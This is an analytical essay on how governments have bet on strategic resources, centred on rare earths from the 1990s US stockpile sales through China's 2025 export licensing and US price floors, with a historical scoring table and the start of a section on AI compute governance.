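American officials considered rare earths important but thought supply was safe. The U.S. Bureau of Mines' *Minerals in 1992* included them among 34 minerals highly important to the economy or defence. In *International Strategic Minerals Inventory Summary Report*, Jackson and Christiansen (1993) counted the world's deposits for six governments and found more than enough for the foreseeable future, although 52 percent of the economic resources were in China. They expected consumption to grow by about 2.6 percent a year. Hedrick expected an "increasingly competitive and diverse group" of suppliers.

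Hedrick's forecast was right about geology, because the world has never been short of ore, but too low on demand. At the 2.6 percent annual growth he predicted, output would have risen from 67,000 tonnes around 1989 to about 170,000 in 2025, but actual output reached 390,000. His forecast about suppliers was badly wrong. In the year he made it, he reported that the owners of Mount Weld, a rich Australian deposit, had shelved their project, and that a plant in Malaysia was about to close because of Chinese competition.

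The stockpile's managers relied on similarly optimistic assumptions. Planners set its goals partly by rating how reliable foreign suppliers would be in a war. According to GAO's *National Defense Stockpile*, the State Department warned that the ratings it had supplied were highly subjective and accurate for a few months at best. Substituting other ratings as a test raised the total requirement by about half. The government was using the State Department's ratings to decide on sales that would take years to reverse.

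The stockpile held yttrium and 457 tonnes of mixed rare earths in sodium sulfate, although some accounts say yttrium was its only rare earth. Officials classed all 457 tonnes as surplus throughout 1994, and Hedrick records that they sold the material between January and September 1995. The last 386 tonnes left the warehouses between January and May 1998.

Mountain Pass stopped refining in March 1998 because of low world prices and a blocked wastewater pipe that ran under land belonging to several federal and state authorities, according to Hedrick. By 1999 the mine's output was down to about 5,000 tonnes, according to USGS. Its owner, the oil company Unocal, had little reason to try to save it. USGS reports that Unocal's whole minerals business had revenue of $28 million in 2001, while the company had set aside $87 million to clean up four old sites, including two closed rare earth plants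 in Pennsylvania. In 2002 the mill was processing only ore that the company had already mined. Hedrick remarked that year that rare earths might be needed in the stockpile again.

No official decided that the country should stop making rare earths. Each agency dealt with its own permit, budget or surplus, and nobody was responsible for the industry as a whole. Ding and Dafoe describe this kind of externality.

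Selling the stock did little harm in itself. If neodymium made up about 15 percent of the 457 tonnes, a typical share for such mixtures, the stock held enough for around 200 tonnes of magnets, but it would first have needed separating. Losing the separation plant and the magnet factories did far more harm.

### The cutoff of 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but the traders said shipments did not return to normal until November. China denied imposing an embargo, and researchers who later checked Japanese port records found no uniform drop in arrivals.

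In July, before the collision, China had cut its export quota for the year by about 40 percent, to roughly 30,000 tonnes. Buyers then panicked, and prices kept rising until the middle of 2011, long after shipments to Japan had resumed. A two-month stoppage therefore does not explain the rise, even if every report of it was true. The table gives approximate export prices in dollars per kilogram.

| Oxide | 2009 average | Third quarter of 2011 | End of 2014 |
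|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | 4 | 120 | 5 |
| Neodymium | 19 | 340 | 60 |
| Dysprosium | 115 | 2,300 | 340 |
| Europium | 490 | 4,900 | 700 |

Users responded within months. Oil refiners put less lanthanum in their catalysts, and glass polishers used less cerium and recycled more of it. Magnet makers learned to place dysprosium only at the edges of a magnet's grains, where heat does the most damage. This can cut the amount needed by half or more. In 2016 Honda introduced a hybrid car with a motor that used no dysprosium or terbium. Demand for europium fell most, because LED lamps replaced the fluorescent ones that needed it. Europium cost $27 a kilogram in 2025, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026).

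New mines were less successful. Molycorp, by then an independent company, raised money on the stock market in 2010 and rebuilt Mountain Pass. It planned to produce 19,050 tonnes a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements* (2013), but never produced much more than 6,000. Mining Weekly's *Lower prices spur rare earths consumption, supply remains constrained* reports that in 2014 the company faced technical trouble in its new plant and falling prices. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in June 2015 with about $1.7 billion of debt.

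The Australian company Lynas survived. It mined Mount Weld, the deposit shelved in 1994, and separated the ore in Malaysia. A Japanese state agency and the trading house Sojitz had provided it with $250 million in loans and equity in 2011, and they eased the loan terms when prices fell because they wanted a supplier outside China more than a quick profit. With supplies from Lynas, Japan reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

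In March 2012 the United States, Japan and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization about China's export quotas and duties on rare earths. The organisation ruled against China in 2014, rejecting its argument that the quotas protected the environment. China ended the quotas in January 2015 and the duties in May. By then the quotas hardly mattered to buyers, since exporters had used only about half to three-fifths of them in 2011 and 2012. The end of the duties made Chinese material cheaper abroad, which made it harder for Molycorp to compete in its last weeks.

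### Did markets defeat the embargo?

In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz argued that China's near-monopoly gave it little lasting power. By his account, investors had begun planning mines elsewhere before the crisis. Chinese exporters smuggled rare earths or shipped them as lightly processed alloys, which the quotas did not cover. Users also had plenty of low-value uses they could give up, as Olson would have predicted. Gholz concluded that governments should not rush to intervene over every threatened raw material.

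The Pentagon had reached a similar view. In October 2013 it told Congress that market forces were improving supply, prices had fallen about 60 percent from their peak, and new plants in the United States and Malaysia would add some 40,000 tonnes of capacity that year. American and Australian mines produced less than 10,000 tonnes in 2013.

Gholz was right about prices and the quotas. He showed that a seller with 97 percent of the market could not keep the price high for much more than a year. The weakness in his argument is that he measured Chinese power mainly by the supply of raw materials. The next table shows China's share at three stages. The earlier figures are from the Congressional Research Service, the later mining figure is from Johnston's estimates of output, and the other two agree with International Energy Agency estimates.

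| Stage | About 2010 | 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 97% | 69% |
| Separation into oxides | 97% | Over 90% |
| Neodymium magnets | 75% | About 94% |

China lost more than a quarter of its share of mining but little of its share of separation, and its share of magnets grew. The quotas soon failed as leverage, but they probably worked as industrial policy. They applied to oxides and metals but not to finished magnets, so foreign companies could avoid them by moving their factories to China. The US Trade Representative complained about this in 2012.

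Falling prices also ruined some alternatives that high prices had encouraged. After Molycorp went bankrupt, an investor group with a Chinese minority shareholder bought its Mountain Pass mine for about $20 million, reopened it as MP Materials, and sent its concentrate to China for separation. American mine output recovered to more than 40,000 tonnes a year, but in 2021 the United States made only 120 tonnes of rare earth compounds and metals.

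Officials in Washington could see this. After Congress passed the defence law for 2014, the government began buying rare earths for the stockpile again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Minerals and U.S. Public Policy*. Ten years after the crisis, markets had not rebuilt domestic processing. In October 2020 the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Ellen Lord, was still asking senators to support stockpiles and help rebuild that processing, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Monopoly on Rare Earth Elements* (2020).

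### The controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The seven included dysprosium, terbium, samarium and yttrium. China had already banned exports of its processing and refining technology in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so foreign companies could not simply buy the equipment and copy the plants.

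The new rules applied to every country. Exporters had to explain who would use the material and for what, and applications piled up. In May China exported 1,238 tonnes of magnets, about three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week that month. Suzuki stopped making the Swift in Japan, and the European association of car parts suppliers said several production lines had shut. The price of dysprosium in Europe roughly tripled within weeks. Neodymium, which China had not put on the list, averaged $73 a kilogram for the year, up from $56 in 2024.

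The controls hit the car industry first because it keeps small stocks and because a missing magnet that costs a few dollars can hold up a whole vehicle. The stoppages were short. After talks in London in June, the United States lifted its recent restrictions on sales of chip-design software, ethane and jet engine parts, and China issued more licences. By August, China's magnet exports were higher than before the controls.

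On 9 October China added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list. It also claimed the right to require licences for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The United States had long applied a similar rule to foreign chips made with American technology, and had just extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent. After he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its October measures and the United States suspended its new blacklist rule, both for a year. The United States also cut tariffs by ten percentage points.

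This is much better evidence of leverage than anything in 2010. American officials twice withdrew restrictions they had recently imposed, and rare earths were central to the talks both times. China was also under pressure from tariffs and the threat of more, so it is hard to say how much of the deal was due to the magnets.

### Licences and suspensions in late 2026

China is now extending the truce for short periods. On 9 November 2026 it prolonged the suspension of the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension also covers some processing equipment and battery materials, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Trump and Xi met again later that month. On 24 November China also extended its separate suspension of a ban on selling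 gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that China still bans sales to American military users of any goods with both civilian and military uses.

The suspension never covered the April 2025 licensing of seven elements. Johnston reports that China has begun giving selected exporters general licences, which spare them from applying for each shipment. This makes the system easier for ordinary customers, while officials can still refuse others. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model of coercion, the coercing country benefits from this kind of restraint.

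China has used the system selectively. In July, a day after the EU listed 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies in its sanctions on Russia, China barred sales of dual-use goods, including rare earths, to 14 European organisations, among them the arms company Rheinmetall (Shanghai Metals Market, *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains*, 2026). But in October the commerce ministry said it would keep approving licences for Europe whether or not the American truce lasted (Stenlund, *Glädjebesked för EU*, 2026). In return, it asked for help with European licences for Chinese companies (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026).

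Japan's experience is the most discouraging for diversification, because Japan had done more than any other country after 2010 to reduce its dependence on China. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stressing Japan's dependence, reported that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw material fell by 82 percent in the first half of the year. Lynas had given Japan a second source of neodymium, but it did not separate any dysprosium until May 2025.

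### Price floors, state shareholdings and stockpiles

Western governments have stopped relying on prices alone to bring in new suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which could make the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder, with about 15 percent. It also promised a $150 million loan for separating heavier rare earths such as dysprosium, and committed to ensuring that every magnet from a planned factory would have a buyer for ten years. The factory is meant to raise the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, compared with the well over 200,000 tonnes that China makes.

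The most unusual part of the deal is a price floor. For ten years the government will make up the difference if neodymium-praseodymium oxide sells for less than $110 a kilogram:

payment = ($110 − market price) × kilograms produced

At the 2025 average price of $69 a kilogram, the payment would be $41 a kilogram. Mountain Pass is designed to produce about 6,000 tonnes a year, so the annual cost at full output would be about $250 million. That is expensive for one mine, but it protects the company from the kind of price fall that ruined Molycorp. China therefore has less reason to cut prices to try to bankrupt it.

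In November 2025 the government announced a $620 million loan and a $50 million investment for the magnet maker Vulcan Elements. In January 2026 it announced up to $1.6 billion in loans and grants for USA Rare Earth, in return for a stake of about 10 percent. Together with the MP Materials shares and loan, these commitments total up to about $2.8 billion, not counting any payments under the price floor.

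Johnston's figures show what the United States was producing by the end of 2025.

| Tonnes of rare earth oxide equivalent | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined concentrate | 42,400 | 41,600 | 45,500 | 51,000 |
| Compounds and metals | 120 | 800 | 4,300 | 8,900 |
| Exports of ores and compounds | 45,700 | 20,700 | 37,500 | 14,000 |

The figure in the second row is the important one, and it has grown more than seventyfold in four years. Most of that growth came before the price floor, from earlier investments by MP Materials and the Pentagon. The country's imported share of compounds and metals still rose from 53 to 67 percent in 2025, because imports more than doubled. The total value of those imports fell slightly, so most of the increase must have been in cheap materials such as cerium and lanthanum.

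For the 2025 fiscal year, stockpile officials had permission to buy up to 300 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, 450 tonnes of magnet blocks and 60 tonnes of samarium-cobalt alloy. The oxide would cost only about $21 million at the 2025 price. The Pentagon uses less than 5 percent of the rare earths the United States consumes, so a reserve this size could help arms makers through a cutoff, but it would do little for carmakers. American buyers import roughly 7,000 tonnes of magnets from China in a normal year, so 450 tonnes would last them about three weeks.

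A guaranteed price can also produce a glut, as the Atomic Energy Commission's guarantee for uranium did within ten years. The greater risk here is that the money goes to the wrong elements. The price floor covers neodymium and praseodymium, which China left off its April list, while the shortages of 2025 were in dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. The loan for heavier rare earths addresses this gap, but it is a small part of the total.

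### Scoring the rare earth bets

For the American withdrawal, as for the helium sales, the scarcity test is whether supply stayed as plentiful and varied as officials expected.

| Bet | Need test | Scarcity test | Control test | Years it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's support for its industry | Passed | Passed for separation and magnets, weakened for ore | Passed, at a high cost in pollution | 1990s to the present |
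| American withdrawal | Passed: world output grew sixfold | Failed: supply became concentrated in China | Failed: little protection in 2010 or 2025 | 1990s to 2010 |
| China's restrictions of 2010 | Passed | Failed for ore, passed for processing | Unclear against Japan, and gone by 2012 | 2010 to about 2012 |
| China's licensing since 2025 | Passed | Passed so far | Passed so far: the United States made concessions | From April 2025 |
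| American price floor, shareholdings and stocks | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | From July 2025 |

In 2010 China, much like Britain under the Stevenson plan, restricted the supply of a raw material that others could produce or use less of. In 2025 it restricted a few elements that hardly anyone else could separate, along with the magnets made from them, and it had already blocked exports of the technology. Carmakers could not get around these controls by opening a mine or buying smuggled material. People who concluded from the 2010 episode that the dependence was over had looked at mines and prices, but the bottleneck was in separation plants and magnet factories.

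The 2025 controls are only twenty months old, and the Stevenson plan also looked successful at that point. Lynas and MP Materials are working on the heavier elements, and carmakers have a strong reason to design motors without them. This time, though, governments have promised to keep paying the new producers if the price falls.

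## How often the bets held, and why they failed

Governments intended sixteen of the bets described so far to last for years, and all sixteen are now at least ten years old. In the table, the number under each test is the last checkpoint (10, 20 or 40 years after the commitment) at which the bet still passed, counting partial passes. A 0 means the bet had failed by year ten. An asterisk means it is too recent for the next checkpoint, and a question mark means the record is unclear. The last column shows how long the forecast as a whole stayed true.

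The count excludes rows that have words instead of numbers. Three of these were measures for a single emergency, three were decisions to stop holding or making a resource, and the last two are new cases. For the decisions to stop, the scarcity test is whether supply stayed plentiful. The general stockpile rows include the American rubber stockpiles. Four commitments made since 2022 are too recent to include.

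| Year | State | Forecast | Purpose | Need | Scarcity | Control | Years held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c. 1560 | England | Saltpeter must come from English soil | Insurance | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| 1758 | Britain | Bengal will stay the main source of saltpeter | Both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 110 |
| 1775 | France | Saltpeter imports will stay at risk | Insurance | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 or more |
| 1880 | Chile | The world will keep buying desert nitrate | Revenue | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
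| 1916 | United States | Nitrate imports will stay at risk | Insurance | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1922 | Britain | Buyers cannot avoid British rubber | Leverage | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1925 | United States | Airships will need American helium | Leverage | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1942 | United States | The country needs its own synthetic rubber | Insurance | 40 | 40 | 40 | Over 80 |
| 1944 | United States, Britain | Two allies can own nearly all uranium ore | Both | 40 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
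| 1946 | United States | A long war will cut off dozens of materials | Insurance | 40 | 40 | ? | 44 |
| 1948 | United States | Uranium ore will be short | Insurance | 40 | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| 1960 | United States | Federal agencies will need scarce helium | Insurance | 40 | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| 1971 | United States and others | Reactors will run short of uranium | Insurance | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970s | Exporting countries | Few states will master enrichment or reprocessing | Leverage | 40 | 40 | 40 | About 50 |
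| 1990 | China | The world will need Chinese rare earths | Both | 20* | 20* | 20* | 36 |
| 2010 | China | Buyers cannot replace Chinese rare earths | Leverage | 10* | 10* | 0 | 2 |
| 1861 | Britain | The Union needs Indian saltpeter | Leverage | Passed | Passed | Unclear | Under 1 |
| 1939 | United States | War will cut off imports | Insurance | Passed | Passed | Partly | 2 |
| 1942 | United States | Guayule can replace imported rubber | Insurance | Passed | Passed | Failed | 0 |
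| 1990s | United States | Rare earths will stay easy to buy | Disposal | Passed | Failed | Failed | About 15 |
| 1992 | United States | Nobody will miss most of the stockpile | Disposal | Mixed | Held, then failed | Held, then failed | 18 |
| 1996 | United States | Nobody will miss the helium reserve | Disposal | Passed | Failed | Partly | 10 |
| 1808 | Britain | The navy will need oak when the trees mature | Insurance | Failed | Failed | Failed | About 50 |
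| 1914 | Britain | The navy needs an oil supplier it controls | Insurance | Passed | Partly | Passed to 1951 | 37 |

### What sixteen cases can show

With so few cases, the true rate of success could be far from the observed one. A simple way to show this is to add two passes and two failures to the count and go two standard errors either side:

p = (passes + 2) ÷ (bets + 4)

interval = p ± 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ (bets + 4))

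Six of 13 bets passed for control at 40 years, so p is 8 ÷ 17, or 0.47, and the margin is 2 × √(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 17), or 0.24. The true pass rate could plausibly be from 23 to 71 percent.

| Test | At 10 years | At 20 years | At 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 16 of 16 (77 to 100%) | 15 of 15 (75 to 100%) | 14 of 14 (74 to 100%) |
| Scarcity | 10 of 16 (38 to 82%) | 9 of 15 (35 to 81%) | 8 of 14 (32 to 79%) |
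| Control | 10 of 15 (41 to 85%) | 10 of 14 (44 to 89%) | 6 of 13 (23 to 71%) |

These intervals are wide, but they should be wider still, because the formula treats the cases as independent and they are not. Five of the 16 concern nitrates, and the United States made 8 of the 16 bets, alone or with allies. The scoring is also generous. If only full passes count, the number of bets that pass on control falls from 10 of 15 to 4 at year 10, and from 6 of 13 to 2 at year 40.

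The six bets on scarcity that failed all did so within about ten years. Eight bets that passed at year ten are old enough to check at year 40, and all eight still passed. In several of the failures, the alternative already existed when the government acted. Dutch rubber trees had been planted by 1922, and BASF had been making ammonia for three years when Congress paid for the US nitrate plants.

The end of scarcity did less harm to policies meant to secure a country's own supply than to those meant to give it power over others. American purchases of uranium and helium helped create the surpluses that made the purchases look unnecessary, but the country still had a secure supply. The Stevenson plan and the uranium trust were useful only while rivals had no other source.

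### Correcting for famous cases

Historians write about resources that caused wars, price spikes or scandals, so these cases are not a fair sample. The fourteen strategic materials that American officials listed in January 1940 are a better sample for the need test, because nobody chose them with hindsight. Seven, including rubber, still have important uses, and the other seven have lost the uses that put them on the list. The same formula gives a range of 26 to 74 percent. The list tests need over 85 years instead of 40, but nylon and synthetic drugs began to replace silk and quinine within a few years. The perfect need score in the table is therefore misleading. Nitrates, rubber and uranium became famous cases partly because people kept needing them.

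There is no equally good sample for control, but we can calculate how much forgotten cases could change the result. If historians have overlooked ten bets that quietly succeeded, the 40-year rate rises from 46 to 70 percent (16 of 23), and if those ten failed, it falls to 26 percent (6 of 23). Both kinds exist, because few people notice a reserve that deters an embargo or a forest that no shipyard ever used.

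### Oak for navies, oil from Persia

Several navies planted oak forests for building warships. The biggest timbers in a warship came from oaks about 200 years old, and a ship in the Danish fleet took about 2,000 trees on average, according to the International Oak Society. In 1668 Parliament set aside 11,000 acres for planting in the Forest of Dean in western England, but foresters had enclosed only 676 of them when Admiral Nelson visited in 1802. *Celebrating the Tradition of Managing Trees in the Forest of Dean* (Guest, 2009) credits Nelson's report on the forest with prompting a new law in 1808. By 1818 foresters had enclosed and planted the rest, despite a plague of mice that destroyed about 200,000 seedlings and acorns.

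Nelson predicted in a memorandum, reproduced in Woodland Heritage's *Nelson and the Forest of Dean*, that in forty years the forest would yield valuable timber for many naval uses, though not for the largest warships. Navies still built in wood forty years after the law, so this bet would have passed the need test at every checkpoint in the table. But Britain launched its first iron-hulled armoured warship in 1860, when the new oaks were about fifty years old. The last significant loads for the navy had left the forest in 1855, and most of the oak later went into mines.

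Sweden planted more than 300,000 oaks for its fleet on the island of Visingsö from the 1830s. The fleet used none of them, and Jönköping Municipality's *Visingsö ekskog* lists floors and whisky barrels among their uses. The United States reserved forests of live oak, an exceptionally strong wood, from 1828. The country had a virtual monopoly on live oak by 1831, according to the National Park Service's *The Live Oak Tree*, but the wood lost its military value when navies switched to steam power and metal ships.

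Britain's bet on Persian oil went much better. The navy was converting from coal, and Britain had almost no oil of its own. In June 1914 the House of Commons approved £2.2 million for a controlling interest in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (Century Ireland's *British government buys Anglo-Persian Oil Company* (1914)). Churchill, the navy minister, told MPs that the poorer wells alone would meet the navy's needs for many years and that ownership would let the government control the price of its fuel, according to Papers Past's *Persian Oilfields*. A thirty-year contract gave the navy oil at a large discount.

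The shares also made money. The government's holding reached a nominal £5.2 million by 1920 (Hansard (1920)), and by December 1937 the government had received £16 million in interest and dividends (Hansard (1937)). Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* puts the government's dividends up to 1951 at £49 million on about £5 million invested, or roughly 26 percent a year before inflation. The company also paid Britain £175 million in tax, but Britain could have taxed a British company without owning any of it.

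Oil became much more plentiful than the navy had feared, as companies opened large fields elsewhere, but Britain still had to import nearly all of its supply. It also needed troops to keep the Persian source, so it raised a local force to protect its oil interests during the First World War and occupied southern Iran in the Second. Iran had received £118 million for its oil by the time it nationalised the industry in 1951. The company regained only a 40 percent share, in a consortium formed in 1954.

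### Did official scores predict disruptions?

Lists of critical materials offer a less selective test, because officials name the materials before anyone knows which will run short. *Validation of the Interagency Screening Tool for Critical Materials* (O’Shea, Sansoucy and colleagues, 2016), by a student team working for the U.S. Department of Energy, tried such a check on the federal government's screening tool. The tool combined supply risk, production growth and price volatility into one score, and flagged any material scoring above 0.335. The team picked seven materials whose markets had gone through a shortage, price spike or similar upset since 1999, and checked whether the tool would have flagged them.

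The tool flagged palladium, tungsten, tantalum and rare earths, and missed tin, nickel and tellurium. With only seven cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 85 percent. The amount of warning it gave is also unclear, because one of the team's tables shows it flagging palladium from 1996, three years before the trouble began, and another shows it doing so only from 1999.

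Including price volatility delayed the warnings, because prices usually stayed stable until a disruption had started. The team caught more cases by giving volatility less weight, but they tested the new weights on the same seven materials, so the improvement may not carry over to others. Some of their versions flagged rare earths in every year from 1996 to 2013, so they would have caught a disruption in any of those years. The check did not measure how often the tool raises false alarms, because the team did not run the tool on materials whose markets had stayed stable.

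*A review of methods and data to determine raw material criticality* (2020) concluded that researchers do not understand well how the usual indicators lead to outcomes. *Estimating the probability of export restrictions to inform mineral criticality* (Ryter and Nassar, 2025) replaced subjective risk ratings with an estimated probability that each country will restrict exports of each mineral. Its models differed considerably on where the risk was highest, though in the combined result it was particularly high for Indonesia, China, Tanzania and the United States. Anyone can later compare these probabilities with what countries did, which is a fairer test than picking known disruptions afterwards.

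### What ended the bets, and how fast

Four of the six scarcity predictions in the table failed because of new supply. New supply arrives fastest when someone has already planted or found it, which is why Britain's leverage over rubber faded after about three years, although the Stevenson plan ran for six. Searching from scratch usually takes longer. Russia supplied about 95 percent of the world's platinum until the revolution of 1917 disrupted its exports, and CSIS notes that the United States found a stable replacement only in 1923, after discoveries in South Africa.

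Substitution begins within months, as buyers give up the least valuable uses, but new designs and processes take years. *What exactly is the panic in Critical Minerals about?* (Parsons, de Vanssay and Zhang, 2026) cites estimates that a 10 percent rise in the price of oil reduces American use by 0.5 percent in the short run and 4.5 percent in the long run. Replacing a major fuel takes longer still. Oil's share of the world's energy took fifty years to fall from its peak of 46 percent to below 30 percent.

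Demand can change quickly if it depends on one customer or one plan. Forecasts of federal helium use fell by 85 percent in two years when Congress cut the space programme, and most of the American stockpile became surplus in 1958 when planners assumed a shorter war. Demand for naval oak lasted longer, but ironclads replaced wooden warships about fifty years after the oaks were planted, before the trees had matured.

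The bottleneck tends to take a decade or more to shift. Control of uranium moved from mines to enrichment plants between the mid-1940s and the late 1950s. In rare earths, separation and magnet-making moved to China over roughly fifteen years. A government that watched only ore prices would have thought its position was improving.

Export controls and high taxes speed up all these changes. After the Berlin blockade of 1948, the Soviet Union stopped selling manganese and chromium to the United States. It had met a third of American demand for manganese and a quarter for chromium. American and World Bank loans then paid for railways, ports and power supplies to bring manganese from the Gold Coast (now Ghana), India and South Africa. In 1974 Jamaica raised its taxes on bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Its share of world bauxite output fell from 18.3 to 11.8 percent in two years, though a recession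 in the aluminium industry contributed. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 helped raise the price of oil from $2.90 to $11.65 a barrel. Parsons and colleagues report that American dependence on OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, then fell from nearly 70 percent to about 37 percent by the early 1980s, mainly because of offshore oil.

Traders can get around a control even sooner. When China's recorded germanium exports to the United States fell to zero, its exports to Belgium rose by about 224 percent between 2022 and 2024, nearly enough to offset the loss.

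Some bets ended because another government took the asset, a risk that no forecast of supply and demand would have revealed. Iran's oil was one example. Another came in 1960, when Cuba nationalised nickel companies in which Washington had invested more than $100 million.

Parsons and colleagues conclude from the oil record that markets will solve most of the problem with critical minerals and that governments should rarely intervene. Their argument is convincing for the long run. But they judge the danger partly by the value of the imports, about 1 percent of the American total, which is a poor measure of the damage a cutoff could do. In 2025, for example, car factories stopped because they lacked magnets that cost a few dollars each.

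### Olson's argument and the time it needs

In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), Olson gave the general reason for expecting such bets to fail. In a working market, people buy each good until the last dollar they spend on it is worth about as much to them as the last dollar spent on anything else. Losing a little food therefore hurts about as much as losing the same value of any other good. According to VoxEU, he also criticised the models planners used to choose bombing targets, which assumed that industry always needs inputs in fixed proportions.

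In an invented example, a country uses 100 tonnes of a metal a year, 20 in engines that cannot work without it and 80 in products that could use a substitute at slightly higher cost. If an enemy cuts off half the supply, the country can still make all its engines, because 50 tonnes remain and the engines need only 20. A model that assumes fixed proportions would wrongly predict half as many engines. If the enemy cuts off 90 percent, only 10 tonnes remain and engine output falls by half. That is why Olson thought his argument was strongest for rich countries and partial interruptions.

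The main objection is that a country may not have time to make these changes, because its stocks must last until the substitutes arrive. In April 1942 the United States had less than ten months' supply of rubber, and its first large butadiene plant was still a year away. Cutting use by 19 percent would have made the supply last the year, and a country with so many private cars could do that. Germany had less nitrogen to spare in 1914 and had to take it from its farms.

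Both positions fit the record. Olson's argument explains why the Stevenson plan and China's 2010 restrictions lost their force within about three years. The objection explains why a cutoff can still work in the meantime. In 2025 car factories stopped within weeks of China's new licensing rules, and Washington made concessions long before anyone could have built magnet plants elsewhere. Olson's argument is therefore a good reason not to pay for decades of self-sufficiency, but a weak reason not to hold a year or two of stock.

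### Do missed alarms cost more than false ones?

On Field's figures, a large rubber stockpile was worth buying if the chance of a cutoff was above about 36 percent. That threshold comes from comparing the costs of the two errors:

chance of a cutoff > false alarm cost ÷ (false alarm cost + missed alarm cost)

For rubber, the false alarm costs $780 million and the missed alarm costs an extra $1,380 million. If the government could have resold unused rubber for half the $600 million purchase price, the false alarm would have cost $480 million, and the threshold would have been 26 percent.

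False alarms often cost less than they appear to, partly because governments can resell what they stockpiled. The American stockpile held $3.4 billion more than its wartime requirement in 1962, but by the end of 1965 the government had sold $1.6 billion of materials, according to CSIS. Helium sales eventually repaid all of the helium programme's debt. Money spent on the wrong technology is harder to recover, and the United States got little back from the $1.5 billion it spent on its cancelled breeder reactor.

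Missed alarms did the most damage in wartime. Germany's failure to stockpile nitrates contributed to hunger, a worse harm than the financial losses in the other cases. In peacetime, the harm from missed alarms was closer to that from false ones. The American withdrawal from rare earths led to a few weeks of factory stoppages and public commitments of up to $2.8 billion to rebuild the industry. That is comparable to the cost of the larger false alarms, although the rebuilding is unfinished and the country still depends on Chinese magnets.

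The comparison favours caution only for insurance. A state that overestimates its leverage gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers. When Britain restricted rubber exports, British growers lost between 11 and 25 percentage points of the world market in about six years, depending on the measure. Without the restrictions, they would have faced lower prices at first, but their rivals would have had less reason to plant.

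## How compute became the resource that AI policy controls, 2018 to 2026

Computing power is the newest resource that governments have bet heavily on, and unlike saltpeter or helium, it comes from factories. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, expecting that a country without them will fall behind. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws under which the amount of computing used to train an AI model helps determine which developers must take extra precautions.

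### Data, algorithms and chips

In 2020, the political scientist Ben Buchanan, who later advised the White House on AI, wrote a short explanation of the technology for policymakers. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* was published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Buchanan explained that machine learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. His example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Engineers filtered almost a trillion words down to 540 gigabytes of text, devised an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, and ran it on powerful computers for days.

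Data and algorithms are information that anyone with access can copy at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical goods. In an article for Foreign Affairs the same year, Buchanan complained that policymakers were neglecting compute, which he called "a powerful point of leverage between nations". Another early CSET report pointed out that the United States and a few allies were the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs needed to make them, so they could withhold both.

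*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for governing AI through compute. Its 19 authors included OpenAI staff and academics. According to the paper, the compute used to train notable AI systems had grown about 350 million-fold in 13 years. The performance a dollar buys doubles only every two to two and a half years, which would account for a 40- to 90-fold increase over that time. Most of the rest came from developers spending far more on chips, which suggests they found the extra compute worth buying.

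Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is also easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent, because it has four useful properties.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips is made up of 2,500 eight-chip systems, each drawing 10.2 kilowatts. It therefore needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. Satellites can spot a building large enough to house such a cluster, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centers contain ordinary servers.

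Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. The owner of a data center, for example, can disconnect a customer. By contrast, the American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) at a precision common in training. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the chip time for a training run is:

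chip-days = training operations ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds)

Several laws mention 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or nearly four months on 25,000 chips. There is no similar calculation for a research team's talent.

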